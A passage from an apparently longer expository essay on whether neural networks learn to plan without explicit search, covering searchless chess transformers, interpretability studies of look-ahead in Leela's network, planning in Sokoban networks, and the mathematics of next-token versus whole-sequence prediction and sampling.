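Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could reproduce in its own computation. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one machine more than 24 years. The largest network they trained on these estimates was a transformer with 270 million parameters.

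They compared three things a network could learn to predict. The chess position in which White sacrifices the queen on d8 to force mate shows the difference.

- Copying moves. The network receives the position and gives a probability for every move. During training, the correct answer is Stockfish's best move, the queen to d8, and the network learns nothing about how good the other moves are. In play, the program runs the network once and takes the most probable move.
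- Scoring positions. The network receives a position and estimates the chance of winning for the player whose turn it is. To choose a move, the program tries every legal move, runs the network on each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. After the queen moves to d8, the network would have to give Black almost no chance, even though Black is about to take a queen.
- Scoring each legal move. The network receives the position together with one possible move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The queen move should score close to 100%.

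The third method, scoring moves, gave the best results, and the 270-million-parameter network used it. Much of its advantage came from more data, because each position supplied about 29 scored moves but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small versions of all three networks on the same number of examples, scoring positions and scoring moves worked about equally well. Copying moves was still about 250 Elo points behind, which corresponds to an expected score of 19%.

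Copying moves is the method most like ordinary next-token prediction, since a recorded text also contains one continuation and no scores for the alternatives. But all three methods used similar training procedures. Even the networks that estimated winning chances gave probabilities to a fixed set of answers, which were 128 narrow ranges between 0% and 100%. The loss most commonly used for language models worked nearly as well as the one Ruoss and colleagues chose.

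In blitz games against people on Lichess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, the largest network reached a rating of 2895. Memorised positions can't account for this, because chess games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, the network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of them, though only 1.3% of the starting positions were in the training data. AlphaZero with 400 simulations a move solved 95.6%.

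### Objections to the grandmaster claim

Ruoss and colleagues call a Lichess rating of 2895 grandmaster level, but chess players online soon questioned this. One noted that the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from the international chess federation, FIDE, and guessed that Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher for players of the same strength. Another asked for games at tournament speed, or at least a clear statement that the claim was about blitz. The speed matters because people play better with more time to think, while a program that doesn't search chooses the same move however long it has.

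One of the researchers replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people of all levels. The sceptic accepted that it was as strong as described. Another player said most grandmasters have blitz ratings of about 2600 to 2800 on Lichess. This makes the claim credible for blitz, although the games against grandmasters were unpublished. It doesn't show how the program would do against a grandmaster with two hours to think.

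The network's Lichess rating was much lower, at 2299, when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Most people on the site rarely play programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

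The network had particular trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimates treat every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's training did not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. The program also kept no plan from one move to the next. In a game against a person, a smaller version of the network could have played a knight move that led to mate in three, but played another that led to mate in five. That was still winning, but nothing ensured that its next move would continue the same mating attack. A program could keep choosing winning moves this way without ever giving mate, and eventually make a mistake.

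This is an example of good individual steps failing to make a coherent sequence. To fix it, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves whenever both the network and Stockfish scored all five above 99%. The rating of 2895 includes this help from search, but only in positions that were already overwhelmingly won. A training target that gave faster mates a higher score might have solved the problem without Stockfish.

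The phrase "without search" is also questionable, because a program that scores every legal move and compares the results is searching one move deep. It searches far less than Stockfish, since it doesn't consider the opponent's replies, but it does more than a single forward pass. This objection doesn't apply to the network that copied moves, which was weaker.

Critics also said that the first version of the study left out the best networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero also known as Leela or Lc0. The current version includes a large Leela network, which scored higher than the 270-million-parameter network when both evaluated moves without further search. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they wanted to see whether a network could approximate a complex search algorithm, while Leela's developers wanted to build the strongest player.

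In their own tournament, the network was rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish it learned from was rated 2711, so the network should score about 8.5% against that version. Performance improved with more data and larger networks, but they write that perfect distillation of Stockfish is "still beyond reach" and that it's unclear whether a larger network would close the gap.

### Leela's transformer networks

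In 2024, the Leela developers published their own comparison, testing several of their networks on difficult Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. They took the figures for the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues' published results. Leela's newest networks did better than that network when both scored every legal move. The newest one, BT4, also did better when it ran only once and played its most probable move, while the other network still scored every move. For puzzles, this largely answers the objection about searching one move deep.

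BT4 is a transformer, while AlphaZero and earlier versions of Leela used convolutional networks. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring squares, so a piece in one corner of the board needs at least seven layers to affect what the network computes about the opposite corner. A transformer can connect any two squares in a single layer. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* reports that the project's first transformer, in August 2022, was about as strong without search as its best convolutional network. By February 2024, BT4 was 270 Elo points stronger than that convolutional network, an expected score of about 83%, and used about 40% less computation per position.

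Monroe and Chalmers describe this design, which they call Chessformer, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues compare a 191-million-parameter network with those of Ruoss and colleagues. The *Chessformer* team trained its network on games that an earlier version of Leela played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it learned to predict each move's share of the search visits and the winner of the game.

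In a tournament without search, the new network ran once per turn and played its most probable move. It reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter transformer, which had to run once for every legal move. The margins of error are nearly 40 points on each side, so the lead is probably real but not large. The new network also used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. When it scored every legal move too, its rating rose to 2466.

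A single-pass network can therefore beat one that compares every legal move, even though copying was the weakest method in Ruoss and colleagues' experiments. The networks differ in design and training data, so no single cause explains this. One likely reason is that Leela's network learned from visit shares instead of single best moves. Learning from visit shares also helped in Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments. Monroe and colleagues found that networks reached nearly the same strength whether they learned from games played by convolutional networks or by transformers. They infer that the strength of the searching player matters much more than the kind of network that guided it.

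### The same network with and without search

To measure how much search adds, the same network has to play with and without it. Ruoss and colleagues tested a 2020 version of AlphaZero and the large Leela network this way in their tournament, with 400 simulations a move when search was on.

| Network | Game | Most probable move, no search | Best-scoring move, no search | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
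| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero, 2020 version | Chess | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, 2024 version | Chess | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go ratings come from a different pool and aren't comparable with the chess ratings. Within the chess tournament, AlphaZero playing its most probable move should score about 2% against AlphaZero with search, and Leela doing the same should score about 4% against Leela with search. Choosing moves by evaluating every legal move instead raises these figures to 6% and 7%. These results provide the chess measurement missing from the online discussion about AlphaZero, but we can't infer from them what title a human player of the same strength would hold.

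Both chess networks did better by scoring each move than by playing the most probable one. But Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero did much worse in Sokoban when the program tried every move and chose the one with the highest estimated value than when it followed the network's move probabilities. They suggest that the network's value estimates were unreliable for moves it would rarely have played. In tree search, the move probabilities keep the program from exploring most of these moves.

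Search can make a program stronger without taking more time. In measurements by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela took about 117 milliseconds to score every legal move and 116 to run a 400-simulation search, which made it 440 points stronger. The comparison is a little unfair to scoring every move, because the program scored the moves one after another when it could have processed them together. Playing the most probable move took only 4 milliseconds.

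Search seems to add less as the network improves, because a stronger network makes fewer mistakes for a small search to correct. Tian and Zhu had each of their three Go networks play with a search of 1,000 simulations against the same network without search. With search, the weakest network won 85% of its games, a gain of about 300 Elo points. Darkfores2, a stronger network, won 63%, a gain of about 90.

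Chess shows a similar pattern. When both played their most probable moves without search, the new Leela network in the 2026 study was 278 rating points stronger than an older convolutional network of about the same size. When Monroe and colleagues put each into the full Leela engine, which uses search, the lead fell to a little over 100 points. Some of the drop may be because strong engines often draw, which keeps their ratings close together. The new network still made the full engine stronger, and with it Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament. The network is the strongest without search in these comparisons, but its developers still use search in competition.

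A network can play blitz chess well enough to beat grandmasters without search. This counts against the idea that a system must search at every step to make good long-term choices. But the same network usually becomes much stronger when it searches, so a strong network alone does not show that search has become unnecessary.

The strongest searchless players learned from programs that searched, either Stockfish or earlier versions of themselves, so neither result shows that imitating people would have been enough. Darkfores2 learned from human games and reached the level of a good amateur. It is also an older and smaller network, so the difference in strength can't be attributed to its training data alone.

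Search helps much less when the goal is to predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues compared programs that predict the moves of Lichess players in blitz games. A network called Allie predicted 55.7% of the moves correctly without search and 55.9% with it. A newer network from Monroe and colleagues, less than a quarter of Allie's size, predicted 57.1% without search. Blitz players have little time to calculate, so search might help more in predicting slower games.

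## Whether a chess network looks ahead within a single pass

A network that plays strong chess in one forward pass may rely on many learned patterns, or it may compute some of the moves that would follow a candidate move and use them to score it. Either kind of network could find a queen sacrifice, so researchers have to examine a network's internal computations to tell which kind it is.

If a network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about specific future moves, and damaging that information should change the move it plays now. The same mechanism should work in many kinds of position, including some with tactics that never came up in training, where a network that only recognises patterns would fail. Evidence of search would also have to show that the network compares continuations.

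### Looking for a future move inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines one of Leela's networks with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, trained to predict the results of an earlier model's searches. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token. It scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about later moves on the squares involved in them.

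In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. Here, the rook move is the follow-up move and h4 is the follow-up square. The sacrifice on d8 would be a poor test because all three moves land on d8, so nobody could separate information about the follow-up from information about the first move.

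Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. To remove easy ones, they discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They kept only puzzles in which the large network gave each of those moves at least 50%, since a network that fails a puzzle may never have represented the right continuation. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was a single follow-up move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

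The researchers first used activation patching. They made a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the small network's output hardly changed. They then ran the large network on both versions and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed version into the run on the original. If this made the network give the winning move a much lower probability, those activations must have held information needed to choose that move.

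They measured the drop in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the follow-up square at layer 10 lowered this by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The square that differed between the two positions mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the late ones. The follow-up square's effect stood out in the layers between.

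The second method was ablation, setting part of a network to zero to see what it contributes. Jenner and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between squares. Each of this network's 360 heads computes 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the weight that carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square was often large. Setting that weight alone to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

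Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, they blocked the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook would land. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little, which suggests that the network uses the matching heads to work out what the piece would do after its move.

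Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the landing square of the first move, the probe identified the follow-up square correctly 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said he would have worried about any claim about the mechanism if the probe had been his only evidence.

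These results come from a selected set of unusually tactical puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The effects were generally weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner told Filan that some interventions had no effect even in these puzzles. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent but that simpler rules often determine the move anyway. The researchers also couldn't describe the full algorithm, and they followed only one line of play in their main experiments.

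### Could multi-move patterns explain it?

Jenner (2024), in a post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, wrote that he strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence. He told Filan that in a few puzzles with two ways to force mate, the network's estimate of its chances stayed high when he disrupted one and fell when he disrupted both.

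A commenter under the post doubted that the experiments showed looking ahead. A network could learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, White covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would suggest this move in some positions where it doesn't work. With more examples it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. This network would also need information about h4, so interfering with that square would spoil its move too. But if no training game had featured a bishop blocking such a mate, the network couldn't allow for it.

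Jenner replied that the two explanations are ends of a continuum. A network could learn the trick for those exact squares, for their mirror image, for rook mates in general, or for any attack that traps a valuable piece. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed out that the attention heads he had found work in a broad range of positions. The commenter answered that breadth was irrelevant, because a player who calculates can be certain of a mate even if they have never seen that kind of mate before.

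The commenter proposed an experiment to distinguish the two. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but its examples of forced mates would omit one tactic. A network that looks ahead could still recognise a mate that uses this tactic by following its own chosen moves to the end. Jenner expected a network to do so if the omitted tactic was narrow, but was less sure about a broad class such as all back-row mates.

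In September 2024 the same critic published a different test, using problems people had composed to be hard to guess. The network chose the right first move in just over half of 1,895 problems with a single winning move. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, though they should have been harder if it was calculating. Finding the solution should also have made it more confident of winning, but its estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell almost to zero even though the network had picked the winning move.

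Jenner thought these problems were so difficult that the network often chose the right first move simply because it looked natural. He had removed puzzles of that kind from his own selection. But he found it quite plausible that looking ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns.

The composed problems show that the network can't reliably calculate a long mate, but Jenner and colleagues hadn't claimed it could. The problems are weaker evidence about whether it computes one follow-up move in a position from an ordinary game. The patching and ablation results are still good evidence of lookahead in the selected puzzles, but they don't establish that the network has a general procedure that would work for tactics missing from the training games. The critic acknowledged that a clear answer would require control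 over the training data or much better tools for examining networks.

### Longer sequences and competing moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network to study moves further ahead. He reports signs that the network has information about moves up to the seventh, counting each side's moves separately, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, since a probe located its landing square with low accuracy, though better than a probe on a random network.

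The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found was also important in these longer sequences. It carries information back most strongly when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a different square. Cruz found signs of this whether the exchange came at the start of the sequence or several moves later, which makes the mechanism harder to explain as a collection of separately memorised tricks. However, the network depended on different heads for other arrangements of squares, and on partly different heads for checkmates than for other wins. Cruz writes that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

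He also tested whether the network compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. He collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of about 50%. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network takes both continuations into account. But some of the rise is automatic, because the network's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others. The experiment shows that later moves in both lines affect the choice, but not that the network compares the lines anywhere before its output.

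Competing moves seem to have largely separate computations. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of BT4, the newer Leela network, into small units called features. Many features correspond to a recognisable fact, such as which squares an enemy rook defends. For each position, they compared the 100 features that most affected the network's favourite move with the 100 that most affected its second choice. Only 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both, and less than 2% did when the network strongly preferred one move. A single forward pass can evidently work on several moves in parallel. It is less clear how far ahead each computation looks, although Lin and colleagues report an example of looking ahead like those Jenner and colleagues found.

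The main example from Lin and colleagues requires no looking ahead beyond the move itself. White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 ranked this move second, with a probability of 29%, behind a pawn capture at 36%. The network had the information needed to identify the checkmate, including the fact that Black's rook didn't defend h7. When the researchers removed the feature that represents White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the queen move rose to 91%. They traced its original low probability to defensive considerations that had too much weight.

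### Solutions that disappear before the output

The same thing happens in thousands of puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek tested which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if its computation stopped early. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the network's usual output stage, a method known as the logit lens.

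The network's play improves from layer to layer, but most of the gain comes late. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped after 11 of the 15 layers was rated 1082, the one that stopped after 14 was rated 1670, and the complete network was rated 2268. The early layers tend to favour captures, and checks become prominent later.

In many puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output ranked another move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct first move, so in these puzzles it could continue the combination but didn't start it.

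In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate. Yet in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose. The program could have avoided most of these mistakes by trying both moves and comparing the value estimates.

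To test whether a failure to look ahead could explain the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and found much the same signals. The follow-up square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. The single weight in the layer-12 head again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe found the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

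This doesn't prove that looking ahead produced the correct move in every case. An early layer that favours captures and checks will sometimes favour a sacrifice only because it is one of these, and more than three quarters of the solutions begin with a check or a capture. But in 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, when nearly all of the computation was complete. Sandmann and colleagues also took the puzzles in which patching showed looking ahead and the correct move still ranked first after 14 layers. Zeroing the one layer-12 weight removed the move from first place in 30% of them. In the others, other heads or simpler rules must have supported the move.

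Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was displacing the solutions. To measure this preference, they used formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as each king's safety and the threats each side faces. They calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change these scores. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

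They then altered the activations to weaken this preference. The most effective change, made after layer 14, caused the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It restored the correct move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles, the method raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, while changes in random directions had far less effect. At the best setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed but failed 129 it had previously solved.

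The test provides causal evidence that a preference for safety displaces solutions, but the size of the recovery probably overstates this effect. With the same setting, the network also solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Those had no earlier solution to restore, so part of the gain comes from playing more aggressively, which helps in puzzles because they often reward sacrifices. In ordinary games, the last layer makes the network about 600 rating points stronger.

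Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the network was only doing what its training rewarded. They ran the tree search that supplies Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, with the settings used in training. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. They think the positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network carried over a preference that works well in the positions it was trained on.

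These results show that having an algorithm is different from acting on it. A network may compute a move's consequences, combine that evidence with everything else it has learned about good moves, and choose a different move. We therefore can't conclude from a missed sacrifice that the network was unable to look ahead, or from finding lookahead inside it that it will play the moves the lookahead supports. With enough search, the full Leela engine found the solutions to forgotten puzzles, so one thing search does is correct how the network weighs what it has already computed.

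Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one. They also haven't identified how the network implements its preference for safety, and Stockfish's formulas may not match how the network represents safety.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Researchers have traced plans more fully in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns by reinforcement learning and has no built-in search or separate model of the game. It is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its activations from one run to the next. The version in the 2025 paper has three layers and runs them three times before each action.

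Bush and colleagues counted a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these sequences influence what it does. They trained probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board.

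When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, though sometimes with a piece missing. The network extended the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In some levels it began with a short route that an obstacle blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Making the player stand still for the first five steps gave the network 15 extra runs, during which the plan decoded with the probes matched its later behaviour more and more closely. In copies of the network saved during training, this extra time began to help solve more levels at about the stage when the plans could first be decoded.

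Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to represent the long route. When the routes were for the player, it then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they were for a box, the range was 56% to 81%. Changes based on random probes succeeded in at most 34% of cases. Jenner had no comparable result for Leela. He told Filan that subtracting what the probe had found often spoiled the network's play, but that other changes of similar size did too. He said he had never made it choose a different move this way.

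In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of a recurrent Sokoban network as well as its activations. They found that it stores future moves in particular sets of activations, which they call path channels. The weights connecting these channels encode how each action changes a position, so the network can extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. This is a form of backtracking, a standard technique in search programs. Jenner and colleagues couldn't give this kind of step-by-step account for Leela, although Taufeeque and colleagues describe their own as partial.

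Sokoban makes all this easier because nobody moves against the player, and a plan is a path that researchers can draw on the grid. Recurrence also helps, because the network can keep a plan between actions and improve it by running the same layers again. Leela runs each layer once and starts afresh at every move, which limits how many steps it can work through in sequence. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it.

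The Sokoban networks show that training on reward can produce internal planning that nobody designed, but they weren't trained by prediction. Leela's network provides evidence about learning by prediction, because it learned to predict which moves a search would favour, and in some positions it came to use information about later moves to do so.

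## What an exact next-token predictor knows about later tokens

Premise 2 of the argument is that a next-token predictor is trained one step at a time and produces its output the same way. For an ideal predictor, whose probabilities exactly match those of the text it learned from, we can determine mathematically whether this rules out taking later steps into account.

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities:

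p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The bar means "given". The rule holds for every distribution over texts, including one in which every opening depends on its ending. Multiplying the next-token probabilities of such a distribution together gives back the original distribution.

Suppose there are 100 stories about a baker who hides a key, and they differ only in the hiding place and the ending.

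| Hiding place | Someone finds the key | Nobody mentions it again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour tin | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Desk drawer | 14 | 56 | 70 |

When the story reaches the hiding place, an exact predictor gives the flour tin a probability of 0.30. After the tin, it gives the ending in which someone finds the key a probability of 0.9, so the probability of the tin followed by that ending is 0.27. The other ending accounts for the remaining 0.03 of the tin's probability. If nobody had written the 27 stories in which the tin is followed by someone finding the key, 73 stories would remain and the tin's probability would be 3/73, or about 4%. The endings therefore affect the probability of the hiding place, even though the predictor outputs one token at a time.

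The predictor doesn't have to look ahead to get this probability right. A program could find 0.30 by counting the hiding places in the 100 stories, without reading the endings, because the writers had already looked ahead when they chose those places. But counting works only when many texts share the same beginning, and most texts soon differ from every earlier one. A network then has to estimate the probability another way, and working out what might follow is only one option.

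The chain rule also applies to the test that one of Benzon's readers proposed, in which ChatGPT thinks of a number and keeps it secret. An exact predictor of honest players who pick a number from 1 to 100 at random would answer yes half the time when asked whether the number is above 50. After a yes, it would never answer that the number is below 40, because no honest player would say that. At least one number would always fit all its answers, so they would be coherent without a stored plan. The predictor would not have chosen a number at the start, and different questions might have led to a different one.

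### Models that score whole sequences

An energy-based model gives each complete text a score, R, and makes the text's probability proportional to e^R. Because it scores the whole text at once, it can easily give a low score to a text whose beginning doesn't suit its ending. But turning scores into probabilities is difficult, because it requires summing e^R over every possible text.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that next-token models and energy-based models can represent exactly the same distributions. They also give a formula for converting one into the other. If s is the text so far and y is a possible next token, the next-token score q is

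q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here r is the part of the whole-sequence score that the token earns immediately, and s + y is the text with the token added. V is the value of everything that could come next:

V(s) = log Σ e^q(s, y′)

The sum runs over every possible next token y′. When a token ends the text, q equals r because nothing follows it. Applying softmax to the scores q gives the next-token probabilities.

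In the baker stories, a whole-sequence model could give each version a score R equal to the logarithm of its count, so that e^R is 27, 3, 14 or 56. If the model gives the whole score at the ending, the flour tin has a value of log(27 + 3) = 3.40 and the drawer has a value of log(14 + 56) = 4.25. Softmax turns these values into 0.30 and 0.70, the same probabilities as before.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this formula the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation values a position by assuming the player always takes the best next step. The soft version counts all the next steps and gives the best ones the most weight, so a position with several good continuations is worth more than a position with only one. In general, solving such an equation takes repeated approximation. Text is simpler because every token makes the text longer, so no state repeats and we can calculate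 the values directly by working backwards from the endings.

The result also applies to training. Blondel and colleagues show that the best possible next-token model under teacher forcing defines the same distribution as the best possible whole-sequence model. They present this as an answer to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who worried that teacher forcing harms a model's ability to plan. They argue that the objective's best solution is the right one, so if a model trained this way fails to plan, the cause is the difficulty of reaching that solution. They checked the mathematics with small transformers on artificial languages small enough to sum over every sequence, and the two kinds of model converged to the same minimum loss.

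The proof assumes an ideal model that can assign any score to any token after any beginning. A real network has a limited number of parameters and may never reach their best values. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence result leaves out both problems. They add that a next-token model must both judge the next token and estimate V, which may be complicated, from the beginning of the text alone.

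The computation needed to convert between next-token and whole-sequence models shows how much V can contain. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and texts of 10 tokens, converting a next-token model into a whole-sequence model takes on the order of 10,000 operations, while the reverse takes on the order of 10³⁰. Training on example texts avoids doing the reverse conversion explicitly, but the network still has to approximate its result.

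Premise 2 therefore gives no reason to doubt that a next-token predictor can represent sequences whose early steps depend on later ones. Whether ordinary training produces such a predictor is a separate question.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest sequence

A predictor supplies probabilities, and a program then chooses a token. Suppose token X has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, so each complete sequence that starts with X has a probability of 0.06. Token Y has a probability of 0.4 and two continuations, one of which follows it 90% of the time, so that sequence has a probability of 0.36.

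A program that always takes the more likely token picks X and ends up with a sequence of probability 0.06. It misses a sequence six times as likely, even though every probability it used was correct. X's probability of 0.6 is a total over all its continuations, so it doesn't show whether the probability is concentrated in one continuation or spread over many.

Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities avoids this problem, since every sequence then turns up as often as it should. But someone who wants a proof or a working program usually wants one good answer, so developers often make the choice less random. Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 4, the probability of X rises from 60% to 84%, which makes the most likely sequence harder to reach.

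Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply the power to the probabilities of whole sequences instead. In the example, this gives Y a probability of 99%. The weight of a first token x is then

p(x)^α × Σ p(continuation | x)^α

Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. The second depends on how likely the continuations are, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains in its account of related work. For X it is 10 × 0.1⁴, or 0.001. For Y it is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or about 0.656. The network doesn't output this second factor when it predicts the first token, so a program has to estimate it by examining continuations.

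There are far too many continuations of a real text to add up, so Karan and Du use a method of repeated revision:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random place in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities that the model gives the old and new versions as whole sequences. It tends to keep the likelier one, after a correction for how easily the model would have written each version.
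4. After ten attempts at revision, the model continues with the next block.

They tested this on three models without further training, and compared the results with those of the same models after GRPO training, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, solved in competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA).

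| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Whole-sequence sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low-temperature sampling accounts for most of the improvement over the base model. Taking whole sequences into account adds another four to six percentage points, and Karan and Du estimate that this requires the model to generate nearly nine times as many tokens. Their largest lead over reinforcement learning was about 60 points, on the programming benchmark HumanEval with a different model, Phi-3.5-mini. Whole-sequence sampling raised that model's score from 21.3% to 73.2%, while reinforcement learning on mathematics problems lowered it to 13.4%. Low-temperature sampling alone raised it to 58.5%, again most of the improvement.

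A likely answer also isn't necessarily correct. Karan and Du got their best results with α at 4 and write that simply maximising the probability need not produce the best reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) later tested the method on harder problems, using Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and it improved results little. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method solved 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly less than always choosing the most likely token. On the 30 problems from 2025, it solved 13.75%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token.

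In the same test, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and more responses never reached a final answer. One possible reason is that repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable sequences can favour repetition.

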